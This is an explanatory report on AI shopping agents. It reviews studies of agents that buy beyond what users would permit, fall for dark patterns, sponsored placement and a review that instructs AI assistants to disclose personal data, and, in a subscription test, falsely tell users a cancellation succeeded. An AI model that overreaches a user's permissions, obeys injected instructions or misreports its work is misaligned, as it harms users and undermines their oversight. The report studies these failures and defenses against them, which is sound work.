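Surveys differ on how willing people are to let an agent buy clothes. Ecommpay, a payments company, found that more Europeans would leave clothes and shoes to an agent (38.1%) than groceries (35.2%), while Accenture's respondents ranked fashion near the bottom. More than a fifth of Ecommpay's respondents wouldn't let an agent spend anything, another 44.3% would allow up to £100 or €100, and 6% would allow a single transaction above £500 or €500. People are somewhat more willing to let an agent buy if they can return the item. In a survey by the advertising company RTB House, reported by Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials would let agents buy within a $250 budget if they could return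 the purchase within seven days, compared with about a third without that option.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had already used AI how much they wanted it to automate 45 tasks, from finding recipes to getting support when distressed. Many wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. People who thought automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, but privacy worries did not predict preferences once the analysis controlled for other factors. An agent that chooses a jacket for a shopper who enjoys choosing one is therefore not helping them.

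The Accenture survey also found that 63% wanted agents to shop for their "idealized self". This is ambiguous support for protecting the user's reflective interest, because the survey's examples of what that means include both staying on budget, which a user could cite in favour of the $100 limit, and upgrading more intentionally, which they could cite in favour of the jacket.

### Changing one factor at a time

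People can more easily say what an agent may do when they are looking at a particular purchase. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) showed people specific purchases and compared their answers about what an agent may do with what AI models did. All three work at the research arm of the Japanese online fashion retailer ZOZO. They wanted to measure overreach, which happens when an agent goes further towards a purchase than its user would have allowed without being asked.

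Each scenario begins with a shopper who has a recurring concern. For clothing, the researchers took these concerns from real Amazon reviews, such as those of a customer who kept mentioning fit. They then used a language model to help write a card with the shopper's history and request, the product information, the price compared with the shopper's limit, the return policy and the stock level.

Ten clothing scenarios and five hotel scenarios, each with 18 versions, gave 270 cases. In the most favourable version, the item suits the user's taste, the product information answers the user's concern, the item can be returned, it costs 60% of the limit, and there is plenty in stock. Most other versions keep the same product and request but change one factor, such as making the sale final, having reviews disagree about the fit, or reducing the stock. If a model buys in the favourable version but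 stops when the sale is final, the return policy must be the reason. A few versions combine problems, such as a steep, unexplained discount from a seller with no ratings.

Fifteen annotators played the user, treating the profile on the card as their own, and chose the most they would let the agent do: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One annotator judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each.

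Even in the most favourable case, 37 of 63 labels did not allow automatic purchase. Of those, 33 were "confirm first" and only four were "don't buy", so the annotators mostly had no objection to the item but wanted the agent to check with them. The remaining 41% of labels let the agent buy alone, far more than the 9% in Accenture's survey, perhaps because people trust an agent more readily with one well-described hoodie than with shopping in general.

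### Where the models went too far

The sixteen models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and several were small or fairly old. The main prompt said that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want to hear from the model unless truly necessary, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. These instructions push models towards buying, though a real user who delegates shopping might well say something similar.

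When the card described the item as a poor match for the user's taste, the models made 89% of the purchases, though annotators allowed automatic purchase in only 29% of their labels for these cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models were among the more cautious, but they still bought between 57% and 77% of the time. They bought nothing when the card had no information about the shopper's concern.

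Models kept to an explicit spending limit much better. When an item cost 20% more than the limit, they bought it in about 0.4% of cases, and even models that always bought below the limit stopped buying above it. Within the limit, price made little difference. Under the more permissive instructions, the models bought more than 90% of the time whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit.

This is encouraging for the January limit, since a $130 jacket is 30% over it. But the card stated the limit for that type of item next to the price, while a monthly limit requires the agent to remember the rule and add up what the user has already spent. The shoppers in the scenarios also had not ordered anything above their limit, so no model had to choose between a limit and a later order. The annotators did not judge these over-limit cases, so we don't know how many would have wanted the agent to refuse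 and how many would have wanted it to ask.

When the product information was weak, low stock made annotators more cautious, but it made models under the most permissive instruction more likely to buy, by 12 percentage points on average and by 40 for one model.

Shimizu and colleagues tested five wordings of the user's instruction and found that they greatly changed how often models bought. Under the strictest, which included "if there is any doubt, ask me before purchasing", models bought in 34% of the favourable cases. Under the loosest, which ended with "don't bother checking with me", they bought in 97%. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models overreached least under the loosest wording, but they also held back most often where annotators would have let them buy.

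Shimizu and colleagues judged the models against the same labels at all five settings. This makes the settings easy to compare, but it probably exaggerates overreach at the loosest one. A user who said "don't bother checking with me" would have given the agent more authority than the annotators had in mind, so an agent that bought without asking would have been following instructions.

### A second model that checks the evidence

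The researchers then tried a simple safeguard. Before a purchase goes through, a cheaper model reads only the shopper's main concern and the product information, and judges whether the product clearly addresses that concern. If it doesn't, the system asks the shopper instead of buying.

This check stopped every purchase based on missing or conflicting information when it was applied to the sixteen models' recorded decisions. At its loosest setting, it asked the user 181 times, compared with 657 under a policy of confirming every purchase. The separate model was necessary because the buying models had recognised the weak evidence in only 60% of these cases, and even then had bought anyway.

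The result is good partly because the researchers wrote each card so that the relevant information was clearly present, missing or contradictory. Real product pages are messier. The check also considers only evidence, so it would let through a well-described jacket that the user dislikes, cannot return or cannot fit in the budget.

### Learning one person's line

People disagree about when an agent should stop, so a single check for everyone has limited use. The annotators' agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test whether this disagreement was only noise or whether each person had a line that an agent could learn, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to some of each annotator's labels and used it to predict the rest.

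With 30 to 40 labels, the model's median accuracy in predicting whether an annotator would allow automatic purchase was 79%, ranging from 61% to 93% across annotators. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the annotator's more common answer was right 68% of the time in a related comparison. But a learned model reached 82% in that comparison, while choosing the best of 80 combinations of AI model and instruction for each annotator reached only 72%. The disagreement between annotators therefore seems to include real differences between people.

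The statistical model did not carry over what it learned about clothes to hotels. When it was trained on one domain and tested on the other, it picked the right answer out of three only 31% or 32% of the time for the annotator who judged every case, about as often as random guessing. Few users would answer 30 questions about clothes and then 30 more about hotels. An agent could instead collect the labels gradually from purchases the user approves or rejects.

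An agent given a person's rules may still break them. Shimizu and colleagues turned each annotator's labels into a short list of rules, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the prompt. They then counted how often the models bought anyway in cases where that annotator had not allowed automatic purchase.

| Model | Without the person's rules | With the person's rules |
|---|---|---|
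| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, by 35 percentage points on average, and these five include the best and worst results. But with the rules, the models also failed to make 36% of the purchases that annotators would have allowed, up from 15% without them. The researchers tested the rules on the same cases they had used to write them, so the experiment shows only how well models follow the rules, not how well the rules match what a person wants.

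None of the annotators was spending their own money, and the people they played were not real customers with known wishes. Fourteen of the fifteen annotators came from the researchers' professional and academic network. Two of the fifteen co-wrote the paper and supplied 30% of the labels, though the main results held without them. The study is therefore better evidence of which factors affect models' behavior than of how often agents overspend in real shops.

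### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also write their own rules, as the user with the clothing limit did. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond it, including two purchases: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

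One group of users approved or denied each of the assistant's actions. In a second group, an AI model allowed the actions that seemed to fit the request and sent the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, while people asked to approve each action blocked 60% and those with the AI reviewer blocked 54%. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rule writers and the AI-reviewer group was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

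The rules were weak mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. When the assistant asked, they tended to say yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically.

Rule writers accepted both purchases more often than people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 31 rule writers whom the assistant asked about the insurance, 19 (61%) approved it, and the lounge pass got the same result. Among people who were asked to approve every action, 35% accepted the insurance and 32% the lounge pass. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because rule writers who had chosen "never" did not see the request. But only four of the 35 rule writers had chosen anything other than "ask me first" for money, so even if all four had blocked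 the insurance, 54% of the group would still have bought it.

Yan could not establish why the rule writers were more lenient. Fatigue probably doesn't explain it, since they faced about 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for the people who had to approve every action. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so their impressions would not have revealed the difference in leniency.

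The study was small, and Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. The gap was similar, at 25 points, among participants recruited before then, but only 16 of them wrote rules. A more basic problem is that Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the user approved it. Someone who was glad to have the insurance would count as having failed to block it. The study therefore shows that "ask me first" lets through more actions beyond the assigned task, but not that the people who chose it were worse off.

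Yan suggests that an interface should show users in advance how often an "ask me first" rule would interrupt them, and propose narrower rules based on what they keep approving. A "never" rule also depends on software that enforces it reliably. In a separate simulation, Yan used a language model to decide which of an agent's tools a rule covered, and the model failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

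As of December 2026, Meta's and OpenAI's agents ask before each payment, so the closest comparison is the group who were asked to approve every action. About a third of this group approved each purchase they had not requested. Approval screens stopped most of these purchases, but an agent that proposed enough of them would still sell many.

### Instructions that conflict over time

Yan's data include a little evidence on whether people change their minds. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In 56 cases, the assistant later asked a rule writer to approve an action similar to one that person had marked "never" a few minutes earlier. The rule writers approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 approved at least one. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or simply clicked yes.

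These cases differ from the jacket, which is the user's own idea and which the agent can't buy without breaking a standing instruction. Here the assistant proposed the action, and asking broke no standing instruction because the participants had ended up setting "ask me first". None of the experiments tested a model on a request like the one for the jacket.

*Preference Is Not Permission* also does not test whether the limits a person sets on an agent change over time. Each annotator judged each case only once, so the study could not detect whether someone who wants to confirm a purchase at noon would let the agent make it automatically at midnight. If people are more permissive at night, an agent that learned mostly from late-night approvals might buy too freely during the day.

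In a direct test, people would set their own spending limits and use their own money. Some weeks later, researchers would show them tempting offers above the limit and vary whether the agent bought on command, reminded them of the limit or waited until morning. A month after that, the researchers would also need to ask participants what they regretted buying or missing.

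## Can an agent resist manipulation by sellers?

Since 2025 researchers have tested agents in simulated shops, and the agents have often been worse than people at resisting sellers' tactics. Software seems well suited to the task, since it doesn't get tired or anxious about a countdown timer and can read the whole returns policy. An agent that accepted the user's wants and resisted only the seller's tactics would also not have to judge what is good for the user.

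"Resisting" can mean several things, though. An agent could disregard false claims, such as a timer that restarts every night. It could also avoid giving true but pressing cues more weight than they deserve. If a jacket sale really ends at midnight, that is a reason to decide tonight, but it doesn't make the jacket better than another one. In both cases the agent is helping the user get what they asked for. Resisting the seller conflicts with the user's stated want only when the timer has already persuaded the user to order the jacket, because the agent would then have to overrule the user.

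### Position, badges and ratings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES to measure what sways an agent whose user has no particular requirements. The agent saw eight products of one type, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four, and had to buy one. The researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges over thousands of trials. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

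They described the results with a standard model of choice, in which the chance of picking product j is

exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

where U is a score that adds up the effects of the product's position, badges, price and so on. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.06 to the score. A product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time then has a chance of 0.1 × e^1.06 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^1.06), or 24%. With GPT-4.1 the same badge raises 10% to 20%, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 43%. A "Sponsored" label lowers it to 8% or 9%. A warning that only a few items remain also lowers it slightly, though the effect is statistically reliable only for Gemini.

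These models discounted advertising and ignored claims of scarcity, as an agent protecting its user should. But sponsors pay mainly for a better position, and position affected the models' choices far more than the "sponsored" label did. Suppose two similar jackets cost $110 and $130, and the more expensive one sits in the top row, directly above the other. Claude Sonnet 4's scores imply odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the $130 jacket. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain ranked list. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so users who had learned the agent's habits would have had to relearn them.

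Sellers can exploit such habits without lying, so an agent that only screened out false claims would give no protection. Allouah and colleagues asked another AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. A quarter of the rewrites made a statistically significant difference, and the largest gain was 23.6 points.

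The order in which offers arrive also affects agents' choices. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation in which customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants and contractors. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received. A fast reply gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than better quality did, so a restaurant dealing with such agents would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food.

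### Are agents easier to nudge than people?

None of those results shows whether a person would have chosen better. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is inside. In some rounds the game offers a default basket, which contains the most prizes and is usually a good choice.

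The default raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175. Without it, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, less than the 150 that random choice would earn. With it, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all averaged exactly 179.54, probably because they accepted the default every time. Accepting it helped them only because the experimenters had picked a good default. A shop that preselected its most profitable option could expect the same behavior, at least from these models, which are now old.

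*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that looked more like shopping. The researchers used a system called ABxLab to change web pages before an agent saw them. Each of 17 models compared two products and put one in the cart. The researchers added messages to one of the pages, such as a recommendation from a review site, a "best seller" label, or a claim that the product was available only for the next hour. Thirty people did the same kind of task.

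A message raised the chance that people would choose a product by 9.9 percentage points on average. The effect was much larger for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 (37 points) and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 31 each). The paper concludes that agents are more susceptible than people across the board, but nine of the 17 models responded less to these messages than people did. The agents were more sensitive overall mainly because they relied so heavily on ratings. For example, o4-Mini was 81 points more likely to choose the higher-rated product, compared with 5 points for people. Preferring the better-rated of two similar products is often reasonable, but it makes an agent easy to manipulate for anyone who can inflate a rating.

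When the researchers gave both products the same price and rating, the messages swayed most models more. GPT-5's response rose from 13 points to 53. The experiment had no human comparison for this condition, and a "best seller" label does provide some information when nothing else separates the products. So the agents were most open to persuasion when the choice mattered least, or when the seller had hidden important differences.

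What the user says also makes a large difference. In a test with six models, a note that the user didn't trust experts almost eliminated the effect of expert recommendations. A note that the user valued experts made the models follow the recommendation nearly every time.

### Steering with true information

A clear request should therefore help, but it is not enough if the seller controls what the agent finds. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and wrote 52 requests, each with exactly one best product. They ran each request in a plain version of the marketplace and in a version with eight common sales tactics, including sponsored placement, discounts, scarcity messages and charges that appear late. The products, prices and facts were identical in both versions, and every claim was true.

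Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the plain shops and in 17.3% with the tactics switched on. Li and colleagues then tested the tactics one at a time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason briefly. It always found the best product in the plain general store. Sponsored placement alone reduced its success rate to 63%, ranking that favoured the platform's preferred products reduced it to 75%, and late charges reduced it to 83%. The other five tactics, including scarcity and popularity messages, each lowered it by 2 to 10 percentage points.

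Agents failed mainly because they stopped looking too soon. In one test, the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol, now reasoning at length, found the best product in 90% of runs without the manipulation tactics, but in none of the 50 runs with them, because it never looked past the first page.

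The agents also set priorities that the user had not given. When a user asked for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought whichever of the laptops it had inspected was best on the quality mentioned first. A shopper who asks for "a warm, cheap jacket" might therefore get a different one from a shopper who asks for "a cheap, warm jacket".

These figures somewhat exaggerate the harm to users, because the main score gives no credit for a product that is nearly as good as the best one, and few real shops use all eight tactics at full strength. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, found much smaller effects in a simpler setting. Seventeen open-weight models were given a page of six options and told to book the cheapest one that met the user's requirements. Marking a more expensive option as a sponsored "best match" raised its share of bookings from 11% to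 12%. False scarcity and a countdown raised it to 14%.

Liu suggests that the clear instruction, the short list or the choice of models could explain the difference. The short list probably matters a lot, since the users in CAVEAT also stated what they wanted. It showed all six options and their prices on one page, so none could be hidden. Agents seem to cope fairly well with a prominent label on an option when they can see the alternatives, but badly when the shop decides which alternatives they see.

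Other tactics worked better on Liu's models. Adding two unnecessary "recommended" fields to a booking form raised the share of runs in which the agent disclosed information the service didn't need from 2% to 58%. When a product review instructed AI assistants to provide personal details, at least one of those details reached the business in 41% of runs, compared with under 1% without the review. A person reading the same page would probably have found the review odd and ignored it.

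Preselecting extras caused 11% of bookings to include an extra that the user did not want, which never happened without preselection. But when the user did want the extra, the share of bookings that left it out fell from 40% to 22% with preselection.

### False claims and hidden charges

A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) collected 700 web tasks that each contained a dark pattern, 600 on sites generated for the study and 100 on saved copies of real sites. It tested six agents and 200 people who did not know what the study was about. On the generated sites, the dark patterns worked on the agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. The table shows how often each kind of dark pattern worked.

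| Tactic | Six agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Adding costs or items quietly | 50–86% | 55% |
| False urgency or scarcity | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misleading wording or design | 47–66% | 23% |
| Claims about what other people do | 60–94% | 18% |
| Making the user's choice difficult | 86–100% | 44% |
| Demanding an unwanted step | 46–72% | 34% |

Agents came closest to matching people's performance on quietly added costs, where careful reading helps most, and the best agent did slightly better than people. The urgency figures suggest that countdowns can influence agents too. One agent recognised a pop-up saying an air fryer would soon be "Gone Forever" as marketing and closed it. When allowed to reason for longer, the same model also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a clue that the air fryer might be worthwhile, and bought it. The message could therefore influence the model as evidence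 about the product, without making it feel rushed.

Urgency probably has such different effects across the experiments because a vague request gives the seller more influence. In ACES, and in Liu's bookings, the agent could use prices and other facts to choose a product, and scarcity had little further effect. In the air fryer task, the user had asked for "the best" one, so the agent had to work out what that meant, and the seller supplied an answer.

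The generated tasks may also have been unusually hard for software, because the researchers used an agent's results on early versions to make the tactics harder to resist. But the gap was similar on the copies of real sites (55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people). Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference in *SusBench*, where they added dark patterns to 55 real consumer websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups were weak against preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but mostly resisted the more obvious tactics.

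Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, gave five agents 45 shopping tasks and altered the pages during the tasks. In one condition, the shop added an unrequested item to the cart. In another, it displayed a total 20% higher than the sum of the prices. When the instructions warned only that websites might be untrustworthy, every agent that reached the altered cart or total went ahead with the purchase.

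The researchers then told the agents exactly what to check, including whether the total matched the items plus shipping and tax. Purchases with the unrequested item fell to between 11% and 27%. But agents still accepted the inflated total 75% to 100% of the time, and GPT-5.1 accepted it every time. GPT-5.1 noticed more often when the total was 50% or 100% too high. A 20% error on a $130 jacket is $26, which most people would want to know about.

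The same agents differed widely in how often they clicked on pop-ups. GPT-5.1 almost never did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on every pop-up tailored to the user's task, and on 89% of them even with the detailed rules. A user could not have guessed this difference from the models' general capabilities.

An agent can also complete a purchase correctly but give the shop more access than it needed, and a user who checked only that the order had arrived would not notice. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on tasks that required them to grant a permission, such as sharing a location or a photo. When the page preselected and highlighted an option that was broader than necessary, the agents completed at least 98% of the tasks but chose the right permission only 12% to 40% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the three, reached 40%.

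### Do newer models and extra checks help?

Cuvin and colleagues reported that more capable models were easier to manipulate. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL, dark patterns worked on the smallest 39% of the time and on the largest 74%. This may be partly because the smallest model often could not finish a task, and an agent that doesn't reach the checkout can't buy the wrong thing there. The largest completed what the user asked more than three times as often. That doesn't explain everything, since longer reasoning didn't help OpenAI's o3 either.

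Later experiments suggest instead that more capable models resist manipulation better. In the general store with all eight tactics, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 at low reasoning effort never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did so in 12% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 52%. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length raised this to 90%. Liu also found that larger models in the same family tended to serve the user better. So the earlier finding that capability makes agents more gullible seems to have been true of some models in 2025 but not of models in general. Progress still depends on the setting, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90% in the general store but scored zero in the one with 88 pages.

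Warning agents about dark patterns helps a little. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), increasingly specific warnings made six agents about 32% less susceptible on average. Cuvin and colleagues compared two defenses: explaining dark patterns in the prompt, with examples, and having a separate model look for them on each page. On average, agents completed 23% of tasks with neither defense, 43% with the explanations and 58% with the separate model. The separate model worked especially well against false urgency, cutting its success rate by more than 80%.

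A warning can also make an agent abandon its task. With the detailed rules, GPT-5.1 rarely bought the item that the shop had slipped into the cart, but it completed only 9% of those tasks, down from 53%. A user who needs printer paper would rather the agent removed the extra item and carried on, as GPT-5.1 sometimes did.

Changing how the agent works has produced larger gains than telling it to be careful. Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's criteria before browsing, and gave it a tool to check whether it had searched enough and settled the important facts before buying. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, went from 12% to 67%. It reached 30% when the same advice was only in the prompt. In the shop with 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from zero to 80%. The agent took 2.6 times as long in the general store. That hardly matters if it shops overnight,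 but could matter if a real offer expires in ten minutes. The method did little for a small model that had not been trained to use it.

Wang and colleagues had a second copy of the model review each permission, reading the options as plain text without seeing the page. With this review, the three agents chose the right permission at least 96% of the time under the same highlighting and preselection. Much of the weakness in these experiments therefore seems to come from how agents gather and weigh what the shop shows them, which a provider can improve without waiting for a better model.

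### When the seller has already persuaded the user

None of these experiments starts with a user who has already fallen for the tactic. In the jacket example, the timer has worked on the user, whose instructions then convey the urgency to the agent. An agent immune to timers would still receive those instructions. It might even act on the urgency, because models in ABxLab followed a cue much more closely when they learned that the user cared about it. A user who writes "hurry, it's nearly gone" could similarly lead an agent to cut short its search for a better price, though nobody seems to have tested this.

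The agent can still tell the user if the timer is fake, but if the timer is real, resisting the seller is not a reason for the agent to hold back.

Users can make an agent more resistant to a seller's offers by ruling them out in advance. Liu had the models cancel subscriptions on a site that offered a discount or a pause to stay. When the user asked to cancel and ruled out such offers, the agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. When the user asked only to cancel, they accepted one in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three of the 17 models accounted for nearly all of those. If an offer might be good enough to interest the user, the agent should tell the user about it rather than accept it.

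Agents also reported cancellations that had not happened. In 440 attempts on the obstructive site, the subscription was still running at the end, and in 184 of these the agent told the user it had cancelled. A user who is told this doesn't know that the seller's influence succeeded, and so can't correct it.

### When the party misled is software

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 was written to protect people from misleading sellers. A practice is misleading if it gives false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to cause a "transactional decision" (a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy) that the consumer would not have made otherwise. In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive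 biases can still impair such a person's judgment.

A fake countdown is the easy case because the directive bans outright any false claim that an offer will last only a very short time, if the claim is made to rush people into a decision. A regulator doesn't have to show that the average consumer would have believed it. A shop that displays such a timer to the public breaks the law whether a person or a program reads the page.

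The directive is harder to apply to tactics that work only on software. The average consumer would ignore a review addressed to AI assistants and might never see it. A seller could argue that no consumer was deceived or made the decision. The better answer is that the user made the decision through a tool, and that false information given to the tool caused it. If a practice targets a particular group, the directive also lets courts consider the average member of that group, and people who shop through agents could be one such group. Courts would then have to decide how careful an average agent is. Liu's models served the user properly in 2% to 82% of bookings, so a standard based on the best model would leave users of the others with little protection.

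Most cues that pressure buyers are legal if they are true. A shop may sell a place at the top of its search results if it clearly discloses the payment, but disclosure has little effect on an agent. In ACES, the "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being chosen by one or two percentage points, while a better position could raise it by many more. Requiring shops to also give agents an unsponsored list would help more than requiring a clearer label.

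Preselected extras are a simpler case. EU law requires a seller to get the buyer's express consent to any extra payment, and a box the seller ticked in advance does not count as consent. A buyer charged this way can claim the money back. This remedy depends on what the seller did, so it should apply even if an agent overlooked the box. The UK has an equivalent rule.

British law also uses the concepts of the average consumer and the transactional decision, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In *Custobots and consumer law*, written for the law firm Linklaters, Malloch and Rust (2026) ask whether tests designed around human behaviour will still suit purchases made by software. They report that the Competition and Markets Authority's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or delegates it. The authority's guidance for businesses,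 *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says a company is as responsible for its AI agents as for its employees, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers, and does not discuss shops that mislead a customer's agent.

That guidance does address companies that provide shopping agents. In one of its examples, a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. A provider whose agent stopped at the first of 88 pages would have trouble calling the result the best price available.

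Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, is more likely to apply to a shopping agent that manipulates its own user than to a manipulative seller. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. But the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and an unwanted $130 jacket rarely would. An ordinary countdown timer isn't an AI system. A model that rewrites listings to attract other models is an AI system, but it directly changes a program's behaviour rather than a person's.

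The European Commission plans to address dark patterns more directly in a Digital Fairness Act. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text, so sellers are unlikely to face new duties for some time. The drafters could settle the question about agents by stating that a practice that deceives software acting for a consumer counts as deceiving the consumer.

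## Whose interests count when agents negotiate?

In a negotiation, the other side adjusts its offers to what the buyer says and does, whereas a misleading listing looks much the same to every visitor. A user's impulse can therefore raise the price they pay as well as lead them to buy. Suppose the user finds the jacket on a secondhand marketplace and sends an agent to haggle for it.

### What impatience costs a buyer

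Economists often analyse haggling with a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to divide the gain from trade, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Each side values a deal less the later it comes. The seller's patience, s, and the buyer's patience, b, measure how much less. If b is 0.95, a dollar gained in the next round is worth 95 cents to the buyer now.

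Let x be the share of the gain that the seller keeps when the seller makes the offer, and y the share that the buyer keeps when the buyer makes it. The buyer accepts an offer only if it is worth at least as much as refusing and making the next one, so a seller who concedes no more than necessary sets 1 − x = b × y. By the same reasoning, the buyer sets 1 − y = s × x. Combining the two gives

x = (1 − b) / (1 − sb)

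This is the model's only equilibrium if both sides act rationally at every step, and papers such as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compare AI agents against it. If both sides have a patience of 0.95, a seller who makes the first offer gets 51% of the gain. If the buyer's patience falls to 0.80, the seller gets 83%.

Suppose the jacket's owner would accept $80 and the user, at midnight, would pay up to $143, as in the earlier example of present bias. In the model, a buyer with a patience of 0.95 pays $112, and one with a patience of 0.80 pays $132. Both buyers accept the first offer, so the impatient buyer pays $20 more even though nobody has waited.

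Present bias lowers b, and a countdown can too. Liang and Xu (2026) point out in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that b can also represent the risk that talks collapse before the next round. A buyer who believes a fake deadline pays more even though the deadline adds no real risk.

Liang and Xu tested how far AI agents follow this logic in 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They told each agent how patient both sides were. Patience explained 90% of the variation in how agents split the gain that was due to the experiment's design. When the companies' best models faced each other, buyers took 81% of the gain when they were the more patient side and 46% when they were the less patient side. The theory for this game predicted 91% and 13%, so impatience reduced the buyers' share much less than predicted.

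### Which patience to bargain with

People who haggle for themselves are limited by their own patience unless they can convincingly feign more, but a provider can give an agent more patience than its user has. Liang and Xu distinguish the patience set in an agent's instructions from the real cost of delay to the company it represents. Software can exchange several offers in seconds, so an agent could often hold out for ten rounds before a midnight deadline without making its user wait noticeably longer.

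Liang and Xu assume that the company has one true cost of delay, which they can use to judge the agent's results. A user with present bias has no single true cost of delay, because waiting until tomorrow seems easy when the user sets the January limit and hard at midnight.

The January user and the midnight user would both rather pay less for this jacket, so an agent that bargains calmly usually serves the impulsive midnight user too. Paying $132 leaves the midnight user $11 below their maximum, while paying $112 leaves them $31 below it. Holding out for the lower price is therefore worthwhile even by the midnight user's standards, as long as the chance of still getting the jacket is better than about one in three.

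The two judgments conflict over how much the agent should be willing to pay. The January limit can help a user who wants the jacket, because the model predicts a price of about $90 if the agent treats $100 as its maximum and bargains patiently. But if the owner won't take less than $110, there is no deal, and the user misses out on a jacket they would have paid $143 for at midnight.

More patience isn't always better in practice. In Liang and Xu's experiments, when delay cost very little, five of the nine models did better as buyers if their instructions made them less patient than their company. They may have gained by settling sooner, since impatient agents took fewer rounds. When delay cost more, three models did best with extra patience, two with less, and four with instructions that matched the company's patience. A provider would have to test the setting for each model and test it again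 after an upgrade. OpenAI and Google have already replaced the strongest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The agent must also decide what to reveal. Urgency is separate from the reservation price, the most the buyer will pay, and *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, varies the two independently. A buyer with a high limit and plenty of time can still get a good price. An agent that says "I can pay tonight" offers the seller something without revealing that the buyer is unlikely to walk away, as "I need it tonight" would.

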